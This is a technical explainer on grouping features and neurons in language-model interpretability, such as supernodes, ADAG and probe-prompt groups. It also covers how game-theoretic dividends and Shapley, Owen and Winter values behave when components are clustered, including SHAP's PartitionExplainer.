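In one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the 18-layer model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt supplies the N and the model adds "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or capitalisations. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive links to the same later features, so the researchers merge them into a single node, called a *supernode*. On a prompt about capitalisation, the same three features might belong in separate groups.

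Feature splitting is one reason a graph contains so many similar features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Any one "say during" feature is therefore only part of what produces the word.

Depending on the prompt, they merged features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens, or had similar links. In general, they wanted the members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes, since opposite effects would partly cancel. They also tried clustering features automatically, by direction and by their links in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

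The link between two supernodes is the average, over members of the later supernode, of the total input each member receives from the earlier one. Members that get more of their input from outside their own supernode count for more in the average.

The best-known example of a graph with supernodes is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph has groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which suggests that the model first works out the state and then its capital. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but barely affected "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered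 "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of these interventions, so they could not have adjusted the groups to fit the results. But the examples they published are successes, and they estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The size of a group also affects the results. In the "DAG" example, the group that promotes a first letter D has six features, while the group that promotes A as the next letter has one. Setting the A group to the opposite of its normal activation had only a minor effect on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues needed five times that strength to see a clear effect. They attribute the difference partly to group size and partly to the A group acting only through later features. Comparing the raw effects of two groups therefore doesn't show which function matters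 more.

Ameisen and colleagues say that grouping components by hand is labour-intensive and probably loses information. It also makes prompts hard to compare, because different members of a group may be active on each prompt.

### ADAG: comparing what drives neurons and what they affect

Arora and colleagues built ADAG to automate this step. They apply it to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without a transcoder. For each prompt, they take the model's five most likely next tokens and add up their *logits*, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. They keep a neuron if more than 0.5% of this total is attributed to it.

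The next step gives each remaining neuron an *attribution profile* for that prompt, which consists of two lists:

input score for token *i* = *x*<sub>i</sub> · ∂*m*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>

output score for candidate *j* = *m* × ∂*y*<sub>j</sub>/∂*m*

Here *m* is the neuron's activation, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the vector that represents token *i* of the prompt, and *y*<sub>j</sub> is the logit of a possible next token. The first list estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt. The second list estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each logit. ADAG computes both with a modified gradient that treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers.

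People who group features by hand usually look at where a feature is active and which tokens it promotes directly. Arora and colleagues argue that this misses more distant influences. They sampled 128 neurons in each layer and found that the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron contributing most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

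ADAG then compares every pair of neurons. On each prompt it calculates the cosine similarity of the two input lists, *a*, and of the two output lists, *b*. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two with the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is high only if both are. The following invented pairs show how this differs from a simple average:

| Pair | Input similarity | Output similarity | Simple average | Harmonic mean |
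|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar in both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Moderately similar in both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same inputs, nearly unrelated outputs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Same inputs, opposite outputs | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

The final similarity of two neurons is their average score over the prompts on which both passed the attribution threshold, or zero if there are none. Prompts on which only one passed don't count against the pair. Two neurons that match on their only shared prompt therefore score as high as two that match on a hundred. Shilov and colleagues corrected for such chance matches in their neuron groups, but ADAG's formula does not.

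The last step is *spectral clustering*. It treats the similarities as links in a network and uses the network's eigenvectors to give each neuron a position, placing strongly linked neurons close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the neurons into *k* groups by repeatedly assigning each neuron to the nearest of *k* centres and moving the centres, until the centres stop changing. Arora and colleagues chose *k* by hand, using 64 for a set of questions about state capitals.

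They compared ADAG with simpler methods on these questions. One measure was the imbalance in group sizes, which is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. Another was the share of pairs within a group whose output scores have opposite signs for every candidate token. These are the results for 64 groups:

| Method | Size imbalance | Opposing-sign pairs | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
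| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Simple average instead of harmonic mean | 0.40 | 0.5% | 0.14 |
| ADAG without normalisation | 3.05 | 11.7% | 0.20 |
| k-means on the joined lists | 4.16 | 10.3% | 0.02 |
| Ward on the joined lists | 5.18 | 12.4% | −0.05 |

Ward linkage always makes the merge that least increases the spread within groups. An imbalance of 5.18 would result if one group held about two-thirds of the neurons and the other 63 shared the rest equally. Measuring interactions between such groups would be nearly pointless, since one group would contain most of the network's relevant neurons.

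The harmonic mean is the most distinctive part of ADAG, but it contributes little to these results. Replacing it with a simple average raises the share of opposing-sign pairs only from 0.0% to 0.5%. Most of the improvement comes from normalisation, which divides each link by the neurons' total similarity to all the others, so that a few well-connected neurons don't dominate. Without normalisation, ADAG has more opposing-sign pairs than k-means.

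The 0.0% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because two neurons count as opposing only if they push all five candidate tokens in opposite directions. The groups are not well separated (their silhouette score is 0.19), so many neurons could almost as easily have been put in a different group.

Zeroing the groups gives more direct evidence that they are meaningful. On the Dallas question, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the group that ADAG labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. The model still seemed to identify the state but no longer gave its capital. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, as if the model now identified the state less reliably. Zeroing a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%.

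Removing most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers. Those groups may be unimportant for this question, or other groups may compensate when one is missing. Removing one group at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, as with the inputs to an OR gate.

ADAG also labels the groups automatically. To evaluate a label, the researchers have a language model use it to predict a group's input or output scores, then correlate the predictions with the real values. They tested this on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. The automatic labels did about as well as an expert's on input scores (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and better on output scores (0.81 against 0.65).

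Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to prompts that can get past Llama's safety training and found groups of neurons that strongly affect how often the model gives harmful medical advice.

### Merging pieces of weight matrices by description length

A much simpler causal record shows only whether a component matters on each token, not what it does there. Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weight matrices into simple pieces and use such a record to group the pieces. Each piece belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism may need pieces from several matrices and layers.

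For every token, the method estimates each component's *causal importance*, or how much the model's output depends on it. The clustering step treats a component as important on a token if this estimate is above 0.01, and a group as important if any of its members is. It then counts the tokens on which both groups in each pair are important. This is like counting co-activation, except that a component that is active without affecting the output doesn't count.

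To decide which groups to merge, Bushnaq and colleagues look for the shortest description of what the model uses on each token. For *k* groups, the length of the description is

cost = Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> (log<sub>2</sub> *k* + *α* *r*<sub>i</sub>)

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens on which group *i* is important and *r*<sub>i</sub> is roughly the number of pieces in it. Picking out one group from *k* takes log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. The second term is the cost of writing out the group's weights, and the researcher sets *α* to say how much that cost matters. Merging two groups that are often important together saves on names. But on tokens that need only one of them, the description now includes the other's weights as well.

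The formula gives a simple rule for when to merge. Suppose two pieces are each important on *s* tokens and share a fraction *c* of them. Described separately, they cost 2*s*(log<sub>2</sub> *k* + *α*). The merged group is important wherever either piece is, which is *s* + *s* − *cs* = (2 − *c*)*s* tokens, and it contains two pieces. If *k* is large, having one group fewer barely changes log<sub>2</sub> *k*, so merging lowers the cost when

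(2 − *c*)(log<sub>2</sub> *k* + 2*α*) < 2(log<sub>2</sub> *k* + *α*),

which simplifies to

*α* < (*c* / (1 − *c*)) × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) / 2.

Bushnaq and colleagues give the same condition, but their printed formula for the effect of a merge uses one symbol for both the number of shared tokens and the number of tokens on which the merged group is important. The condition follows only from the second meaning. Under the first, merging two such pieces would always lower the cost, even if they were never important together.

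With 1,024 groups, log<sub>2</sub> *k* is 10, and the limits are:

| Share of tokens in common (*c*) | Merge if *α* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 45 |

If *α* is 10, for example, two equally common pieces have to share more than two-thirds of their tokens before merging them pays off.

This rule understates how readily the method merges rare pieces, because every merge also makes the names of all the other groups very slightly shorter, and this reduction counts on every token. For two equally rare pieces that are never important together, merging still lowers the quantity the method minimizes if *α* is below about 0.72 times the ratio of the average group's frequency to theirs. If they are a hundred times rarer than average, the limit is 72. Rare pieces may therefore end up in the same group even if they are unrelated.

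The method groups components by hierarchical clustering. Always choosing the merge that lowers the cost most could lead to a poor result later, so the method adds some randomness. It ranks all possible merges by cost and draws one, with the probability falling by about 18% at each rank. The best merge has an 18% chance of being drawn, and the best five have a 63% chance between them. Once the tree is complete, the method keeps the groups from the point where further merging began to increase the cost. The researcher doesn't have to choose where to cut the tree, although the choice of *α* has much the same effect.

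Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clusters, because they could usually interpret the individual pieces without them. There is therefore little evidence on how useful the clusters are.

### Groups chosen by a language model

Annotating an attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. The model first describes each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant, and goes through the rest in batches of 50. Finally, it merges equivalent groups and drops unhelpful ones. This costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with 585.

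Causal effects play only a small part in this method. The attribution graph determines which features GPT-5 mini is given, but the grouping depends on what the features seem to mean, not on the links between them.

This is enough for simple factual questions. The researchers wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas and applied the method to transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B. On 97 of the prompts, it found a group for the unnamed state or country. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activation raised it.

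Patel and colleagues also compared the method with human groupings of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a summary of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of similar size to the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. The automatic groups had an advantage in this test because GPT-5 mini had formed them from feature descriptions. In another test, the language model had to pick out texts that activate a group's features, and it succeeded 82% of the time for both kinds of group.

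The method did badly on arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues had found by hand that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one working out the last digit and others the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems. Most groups were for particular digits or for numbers in general, and only 12 of 1,885 had names that described a step in the calculation. The groups still scored well on the two tests, at 87% and 70%, compared with 10% and 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the tests measure whether a group is coherent, but not whether it reveals how the model works.

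Patel and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma's neurons. GPT-5 mini put only 21.6% of the neurons into groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. They suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. But the percentages also depend on how many components they kept. They used about 150 neurons per graph, against an average of 45 features, so that similar numbers would end up in groups (32 neurons and 27 features). The extra neurons probably include many with little influence. Still, the neuron graphs lacked some informative groups, such as the Vermont group that appeared among the transcoder features for a question about Burlington.

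Because annotating a graph takes little work, researchers can also look for interesting computations without knowing in advance what they are. The researchers annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model select ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, the sentence described a highway that follows "the North", and Gemma completed it with "Fork". Many features for rivers were active although the sentence hadn't mentioned water, possibly because the model was already preparing to name a river.

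### Groups from probe prompts

A feature's behaviour on a single prompt can be misleading. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in Gemma 2 2B peaks on the final "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested the feature on several related *probe prompts*, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Across these, it peaked on various small words just before "capital", so its function seems to be to promote that word.

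Their method has a language model write four or five probes for each prompt, and records where each feature in the attribution graph peaks on them. Fixed rules then assign the feature a role:

| Pattern across the probes | Role |
|---|---|
| Peaks on one and the same word in at least 80% of probes | Detector for that word |
| Peaks on small words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | Promotes a nearby content word |
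| Spreads its activity over many tokens | Represents a relation or context |
| Peaks on several related content words | Represents a concept |

Features with the same role and the same associated word form a group. Researchers can check why any feature is in its group, which is harder with spectral clustering. But Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds by hand on a few trial graphs and did not measure how much the groups depend on those thresholds.

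In a test of the groups, suppressing those for one state and amplifying those for another changed the model's answer from the first state's capital to the second's for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. This worked for only 0.7% of pairs with random features, matched in number and layer, and for 4.2% with the features that had the most influence in the graph. Success rates were 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names.

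The 72.8% figure counts a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for a suitable strength. The best single combination, at a fixed strength, worked for 44% of pairs. Tests of the random features also allowed several tries and a search over strengths, so the advantage over them is real, but 72.8% overstates how reliably any one intervention works.

Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on the Dallas graph. They tried to change the answer from each of the other 49 state capitals to "Austin", and succeeded 40 times with their own groups for Texas and 38 times with the human groups. Both versions used automatic groups for the other state. The two kinds of group did about equally well, even though the human version contained only 21 features and the automatic one 458.

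These experiments were added after the original proposal. In November 2025, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* described an earlier version of the method and listed causal interventions as planned work.

Surprisingly, for three of the four kinds of question, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the chosen groups did, but they did not steer the model towards any particular alternative. A drop in the original answer after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a group has the function its label suggests. By that standard, the fall in "Austin" to 52.7% in ADAG's experiment is weaker evidence about the groups than the specific switch from "Austin" to "Texas".

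## What does an interaction measured between groups reveal, and what does it hide?

When a researcher applies the two-switch formula to whole groups, the result is exact for the groups. But it is the sum of many smaller interactions among their members, so it can be zero even when those interactions aren't.

### Dividends

Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the components in the set *S* are on. We can divide it into portions, one for each set *T* inside *S*:

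*v*(*S*) = the sum of *m*(*T*) over all sets *T* inside *S*

The portion *m*(*T*) is the *dividend* of *T*. It is the part of the output that the members of *T* produce jointly and that no smaller set of them accounts for. For two components *a* and *b*, the equation gives

*m*(nothing) = *v*(nothing)

*m*(*a*) = *v*(*a*) − *v*(nothing)

*m*(*ab*) = *v*(*ab*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(nothing)

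A larger set's dividend is its output minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. A pair's dividend is the two-switch interaction with every other component off, so its sign has the same meaning as the sign of that interaction.

Dividends come from cooperative game theory, where the components are players and *v*(*S*) is what a coalition *S* of players can earn. John Harsanyi proved in 1959 that every game has exactly one set of dividends, according to *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023), which uses them to divide subscription income. Game theorists usually assume that an empty coalition earns nothing. But a network usually gives some output when all the tested components are off, and *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), a paper on explaining machine-learning models, treats that output as the dividend of the empty set.

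### From components to groups

When components are grouped and each group is either entirely on or entirely off, game theorists call the result a *quotient game*. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) defines the value of several groups in this game as the value of all their members together.

The quotient game has dividends of its own, which we can derive from those of the components. Say that a set *T* "touches" a group if it has at least one member there. When a collection of groups *R* is on, the output is the sum of *m*(*T*) over every *T* inside those groups. Sort these sets into piles according to exactly which groups they touch. Each set goes into one pile, so the pile totals add up to the output, as dividends must. Since a game has only one set of dividends, these totals are the dividends of the groups:

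*M*(*R*) = the sum of *m*(*T*) over every *T* that touches all the groups in *R* and no others

Interactions inside a group become part of the group's single effect. If a group consists of the two inputs to an OR gate, its dividend is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for one component that produces the output alone.

The interaction measured between two groups is the sum of the interactions that cross between them. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) describes a game in which players A and B together make one unit of a good, C and D together make another, and nobody makes anything alone. If A is grouped with B and C with D, the interaction between the groups is zero. If A is grouped with C and B with D, it is +2, because both partnerships are split between the groups.

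Interactions of opposite sign cancel in a measurement between groups. Even two groups of two components have nine dividends that span both groups: four for pairs, four for triples and one for all four components. Two groups of 50 have about 10³⁰, including 2,500 for pairs.

Kępczyński and Skibski call a game "positive" if none of its dividends is negative. In such a game dividends cannot cancel, so an interaction of zero between groups would mean that no members interact across them. But an OR gate is not positive, even though switching on one of its inputs never lowers the output. Checking that no component lowers the output is therefore not enough to rule out cancellation.

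### Four components and three pairings

Take a network with four components and the output

*v* = [*a* OR *b*] + [*c* AND *d*]

Chen and colleagues use a toy circuit of this form. Its dividends are 1 for *a*, 1 for *b*, −1 for *ab* and +1 for *cd*, and all the others are zero. There are three ways to divide the four components into pairs:

| Groups | All on | First group off | Second group off | Both off | Interaction | Reason |
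|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both interactions are inside groups |
| {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 and +1 cancel |
| {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 and +1 cancel |

The measured interaction is zero for all three pairings, although the network contains one clear case of redundancy and one of synergy. All three pairings also give the same four measurements, so a cleverer analysis of the same runs wouldn't help. For games in which only some coalitions' values are known, *A New Value for Cooperative Games on Intersection-Closed Systems* (2025) gives the general rule that two sets are indistinguishable if every known coalition containing one also contains the other. With the groups {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}, the whole network is the only tested combination that contains {*a*, *b*} and the only one that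 contains {*c*, *d*}. The data therefore determine the sum of their dividends, but not each one separately.

The three groups {*a*}, {*b*} and {*c*, *d*} reveal the redundancy. Removing *a* leaves the output at 2, removing *b* leaves it at 2, and removing both lowers it to 1. The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1. The synergy between *c* and *d* is still hidden because they are in the same group. The groups {*a*, *b*}, {*c*} and {*d*} would reveal the synergy but hide the redundancy. A researcher studying a real network usually doesn't know which group to split.

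Exact cancellation is probably rare in real networks, but partial cancellation only requires interactions of both signs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both in the GPT-2 name circuit. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of AND and OR connections with one search method, but many more additive ones with another. Averaging over prompts can also cause cancellation, because a pair that is synergistic on some prompts and redundant on others can average out to zero.

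ADAG's rule against grouping neurons that push the output in opposite directions would not prevent this, because all four components in the example push the output up and only their interactions have opposite signs.

### Switching off and switching on

The result also depends on whether the researcher starts with everything on or everything off. This is already true of single components. Removing one component from the intact network loses the sum of all the dividends it takes part in, while switching it on by itself adds only its own dividend. In the four-component network, that gives:

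| Test | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed from the intact network | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain when switched on alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is why switching components off misses OR gates and switching them on misses AND gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also describes this pattern. A search that removes components one after another and leaves them off may find one input of the OR gate. Once *a* is gone, removing *b* lowers the gate's output by 1, so the search keeps *b*. If it had started with *b*, it would have kept *a*.

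For two groups *A* and *B*, the two versions of the interaction are

from the intact network: *v*(all) − *v*(without *A*) − *v*(without *B*) + *v*(without both)

from nothing: *v*(*A* and *B*) − *v*(*A*) − *v*(*B*) + *v*(nothing)

The second is *M*(*AB*), which covers sets of components that touch *A* and *B* and no other group. The first also includes sets that touch *A*, *B* and other groups. In the first formula, a set that touches *A* but not *B* is in *v*(all) and *v*(without *B*), so it cancels. A set that touches neither is in all four terms and also cancels. A set that touches both is only in *v*(all), so it counts no matter which other groups it touches.

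With three groups *x*, *y* and *z*, the two versions can disagree about whether *x* and *y* interact, and even about the sign:

| Output is 1 if | *M*(*xy*) | *M*(*xyz*) | Interaction of *x* and *y* from nothing | From the intact network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three are on | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| at least one is on | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| at least two are on | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

In the second row, removing *x* and *y* together does no harm because *z* alone is enough, so the test on the intact network misses the redundancy. In the third row, both *x* and *y* are needed when *z* is off, but either one is enough when *z* is on.

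So a pair of groups isn't simply redundant or synergistic. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2018), in *The Shapley Group Value*, give a stricter definition from economics, in which two players are complements only if their interaction is never negative, whichever other players are present, and substitutes only if it is never positive. In the third row, *x* and *y* are neither. Besner (2021), in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*, proves that two players never interact if and only if every set containing both has a dividend of zero. A single measurement of zero is much weaker evidence that they never interact.

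Mathematicians call the full list of dividends the *Möbius transform* of *v*. The corresponding list for removals from the intact network is the *co-Möbius transform*. *Bi-capacities* (2007) defines it with a formula that, for a pair, reduces to the two-switch formula. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens show how the two transforms are linked in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*. Either complete list can be calculated from the other, but measurements of pairs alone aren't enough to convert between them, because the difference lies in the triples and larger sets.

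Geneticists face the same choice when they study how mutations combine. *The context-dependence of mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2015) compares two approaches. Biochemists usually measure interactions relative to the natural version of a protein, which is like starting from the intact network. Evolutionary geneticists often average over all combinations of the other mutations. Poelwijk and colleagues prefer the average for describing a system's general structure, but it can mislead. In the "at least two" case, the interaction of *x* and *y* is +1 with *z* off and −1 with *z* on, so the average is zero even though they interact either way.

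To predict what an ablation will do to a working model, it makes sense to start from the intact network. Starting with no components isolates the joint effect of two groups but puts the network in a state far from normal use. The two versions agree if the two groups contain all the components, because there is no third group.

### What a grouped measurement establishes

A grouped measurement gives the exact effect of removing whole groups, for the researcher's prompts and ablation method. If the interaction between two groups isn't zero, at least one set of components with members in both groups has a nonzero dividend. By Besner's result, at least one component in the first group then interacts with one in the second in some context.

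An interaction measured between two groups doesn't show which of their components interact. An interaction of −1 between two groups of 50 might come from one pair out of 2,500, from many weak pairs or from a set of ten components. If the interaction is zero, members of the two groups may still interact, with effects that cancel out.

Scores from different partitions are also not directly comparable, because changing the partition changes the game, as Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power*. They add that a group can score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them are important individually. In the four-component network, removing {*a*, *b*} causes the same loss of 1 as removing {*c*, *d*}, even though *a* and *b* can each do their job alone while *c* and *d* can do nothing without each other.

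### When redundancy belongs inside a group

Components that respond to the same inputs and push the same outputs can probably replace each other, so clustering by activity or causal effect tends to put redundant components in the same group. Chen and colleagues found some support for this in the GPT-2 name circuit. The OR gates they examined took their inputs almost exclusively from components with the same function, while the AND gates typically combined components with different functions. This evidence comes from one circuit and one search method. There are probably exceptions, such as a backup that stays inactive until another component fails, because the activity of the two would not match.

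If the pattern is general, clustering will hide many negative interactions and leave mostly positive ones between groups. A map of interactions between groups would then make the network look less redundant than it is.

This is no problem if the researcher wants to know how whole functions interact. For example, to measure how GPT-2's name-moving function depends on another function, the researcher has to remove the name movers and their backups together, so they belong in the same group.

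*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) goes further and puts interacting variables in the same group so that the groups' effects add up. It groups a model's inputs rather than its internal components. In one example, the function is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂*x*₃, and all three inputs change from 0 to 1. Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over all orders of adding the inputs, give each input a score of 1. But resetting either *x*₂ or *x*₃ to 0 lowers the output by 2, while resetting *x*₁ lowers it by only 1. *Shapley Sets* gives 1 to *x*₁ and 2 to *x*₂ and *x*₃ jointly.

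To avoid testing every pair, the method tests one variable against a whole set and splits the set in half if it finds an interaction. This search can miss interactions that cancel each other out. Suppose the four-component network had an extra term, [*a* AND *c*]. Testing *a* against {*b*, *c*, *d*} would give −1 + 1 = 0, and the search would treat *a* as independent of the set unless a different choice of inputs revealed the interaction.

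Grouping also helps when the division into components is partly arbitrary. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives the example of a lender that records how many payments were less than three months late and how many were more. The lender could instead record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late, which carries the same information. This change can alter the Shapley values of the individual inputs, but not the score of the group. Something similar may apply to SAE features. When a larger dictionary splits one feature into several, the interactions among the pieces may reflect the dictionary more than the model. Ablating all the pieces together avoids this problem, as long as it removes the same total from the activations however the feature is split.

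Grouping redundant components together makes it hard to tell how robust a behaviour is. Removing a whole group of 50 components has the same effect whether all 50 are interchangeable or one works and 49 are idle. But disabling a single component would have no effect in the first case and could stop the behaviour in the second.

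## How does a clustering tree change the credit each component receives?

Researchers often want a single score for how much each component contributes to an output. When components interact, this means dividing up effects that several of them produce together. The usual method, from game theory, switches the components on one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the output, and averages these credits over different orders. A clustering tree rules out some of these orders, so it can change the scores even though the network stays the same.

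### Shapley, Owen and Winter values

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages over every possible order:

Shapley(*i*) = average over all orders of [*v*(*i* and the components before it) − *v*(the components before it)]

The scores always add up to *v*(all) − *v*(nothing).

Suppose three interchangeable backups produce the output *v* = [*a* OR *b* OR *c*]. In any order of adding them, the first component raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other two add nothing. Each component comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

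Guillermo Owen proposed a version for grouped components in 1977. The *Owen value* averages only over orders in which each group's members appear consecutively. If the groups are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}, four of the six orders qualify (*abc*, *bac*, *cab* and *cba*). Component *c* comes first in two of them, and *a* and *b* come first in one each, so the Owen values are 1/4 for *a*, 1/4 for *b* and 1/2 for *c*.

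Naudot and colleagues describe this as applying the Shapley value in two stages, between groups and then within them. Their formula adds up

[ |*T*|! (*m* − |*T*| − 1)! / *m*! ] × [ |*K*|! (*g* − |*K*| − 1)! / *g*! ] × [ *v*(*T*, *K* and *i*) − *v*(*T* and *K*) ]

over every collection *T* of the other groups and every set *K* of *i*'s fellow group members. Here *m* is the number of groups and *g* is the size of *i*'s group. For *a* in the example, the only term that isn't zero is the one with nothing else switched on, and its weight is 1/2 × 1/2.

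In 1989, Eyal Winter extended the idea to groups nested inside larger groups. The *Winter value* allows only those orders that keep every group together at every level. With four interchangeable backups, the three values differ:

| Value | Orders allowed | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 24 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Owen, with groups {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*} | 12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
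| Winter, with the tree (((*a*, *b*), *c*), *d*) | 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All four components do the same job, but *d* gets four times as much credit as *a* because it joins the tree last. In a tree with two branches at every split, the credit for a redundant component like these halves at each split on the path from the root to that component.

Tiny differences in the data can determine which component gets the most credit. Suppose the three backups in the first example have correlations of 0.81 between *a* and *b*, 0.80 between *b* and *c*, and less between *a* and *c*. The clustering algorithm merges *a* with *b*, and *c* gets half the credit. If a little more data reversed the order of the two highest correlations, *a* would get half instead.

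Grouping redundant components can raise or lower their total credit. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, gives an example in which features 1 and 2 can substitute for each other, but either one contributes only when feature 3 is present. The Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. With features 1 and 2 in one group, the values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the pair's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Among the three backups, grouping *a* with *b* lowers their total from 2/3 to 1/2.

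### How PartitionExplainer divides the credit

The Python library SHAP explains a model's output by dividing credit among its inputs, such as words, pixels or the columns of a table. One of its methods, PartitionExplainer, uses a clustering tree. By default, SHAP builds the tree for a table from the correlations between its columns.

PartitionExplainer starts with two runs of the model, one with every feature masked and one with none masked. The difference between the outputs is the credit to be divided. It then splits the tree at the root into a left group *L* and a right group *R*, and runs the model with only *L* present and with only *R* present. The credit for *L* is the average of its effects without and with *R*:

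credit(*L*) = ½ [*v*(*L*) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(all) − *v*(*R*)]

Swapping *L* and *R* in the formula gives the credit for *R*. The method then splits *L* into its two branches and repeats the calculation, once with *R* off and once with *R* on. It does the same for *R*, and continues until it reaches single features.

For the three backups, the root separates {*a*, *b*} from *c*. Switching on {*a*, *b*} adds 1 if *c* is off and 0 if *c* is on, so the group gets 1/2, and *c* also gets 1/2. Within the group, *a* can add something only when *c* is off. In that case, it adds 1 if *b* is off and 0 if *b* is on, for an average of 1/2. The case has weight 1/2, so *a* gets 1/4.

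Each split requires two runs and leaves four smaller problems, because each of the two branches needs testing in two contexts. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive the number of runs for a balanced tree, in which every split divides a group in half. The paper's recurrence is right, but its final printed formula is wrong, since it gives zero runs for a tree with one split. The recurrence gives ⅔(*n*² − 1) runs for *n* features, plus the two at the start, so the total grows with the square of *n*.

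The saving depends on the tree being balanced. If each split separates just one feature from the rest, the method ends up testing every subset:

| Features | Runs with a balanced tree | Runs with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44 | 256 |
| 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 2,732 | about 10¹⁹ |
| 1,024 | 699,052 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

Single linkage is prone to such chains, which is another reason to avoid it. In SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, which explains about 100 predictions of house prices from eight features, the tree method took 2.1 seconds, while computing exact Shapley values took 10.1 seconds.

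SHAP's documentation says that PartitionExplainer computes Owen values, but Fulop, who wrote an extension of the method for the library, argues that it computes Winter values for the special case of two branches at every split. The Owen value uses one layer of groups, while PartitionExplainer uses a tree of them. Fulop suggests that the confusion arose because game theorists often call Winter values recursive Owen values. The California notebook now mentions both names.

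### What happens when the budget runs out

A large tree takes too many runs to finish, so PartitionExplainer limits the number of runs. In SHAP's *_partition.py*, the default limit is 500, which is enough for a balanced tree of 16 features but not one of 32. With 1,024 features, 500 runs cover 249 of the 349,525 splits.

The method splits the groups with the largest effects first. When the budget runs out, the code divides the credit of each unsplit group equally among its members.

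If only one component in a group of 50 has any effect and the method stops before splitting the group, each of the 50 components gets 1/50 of the credit.

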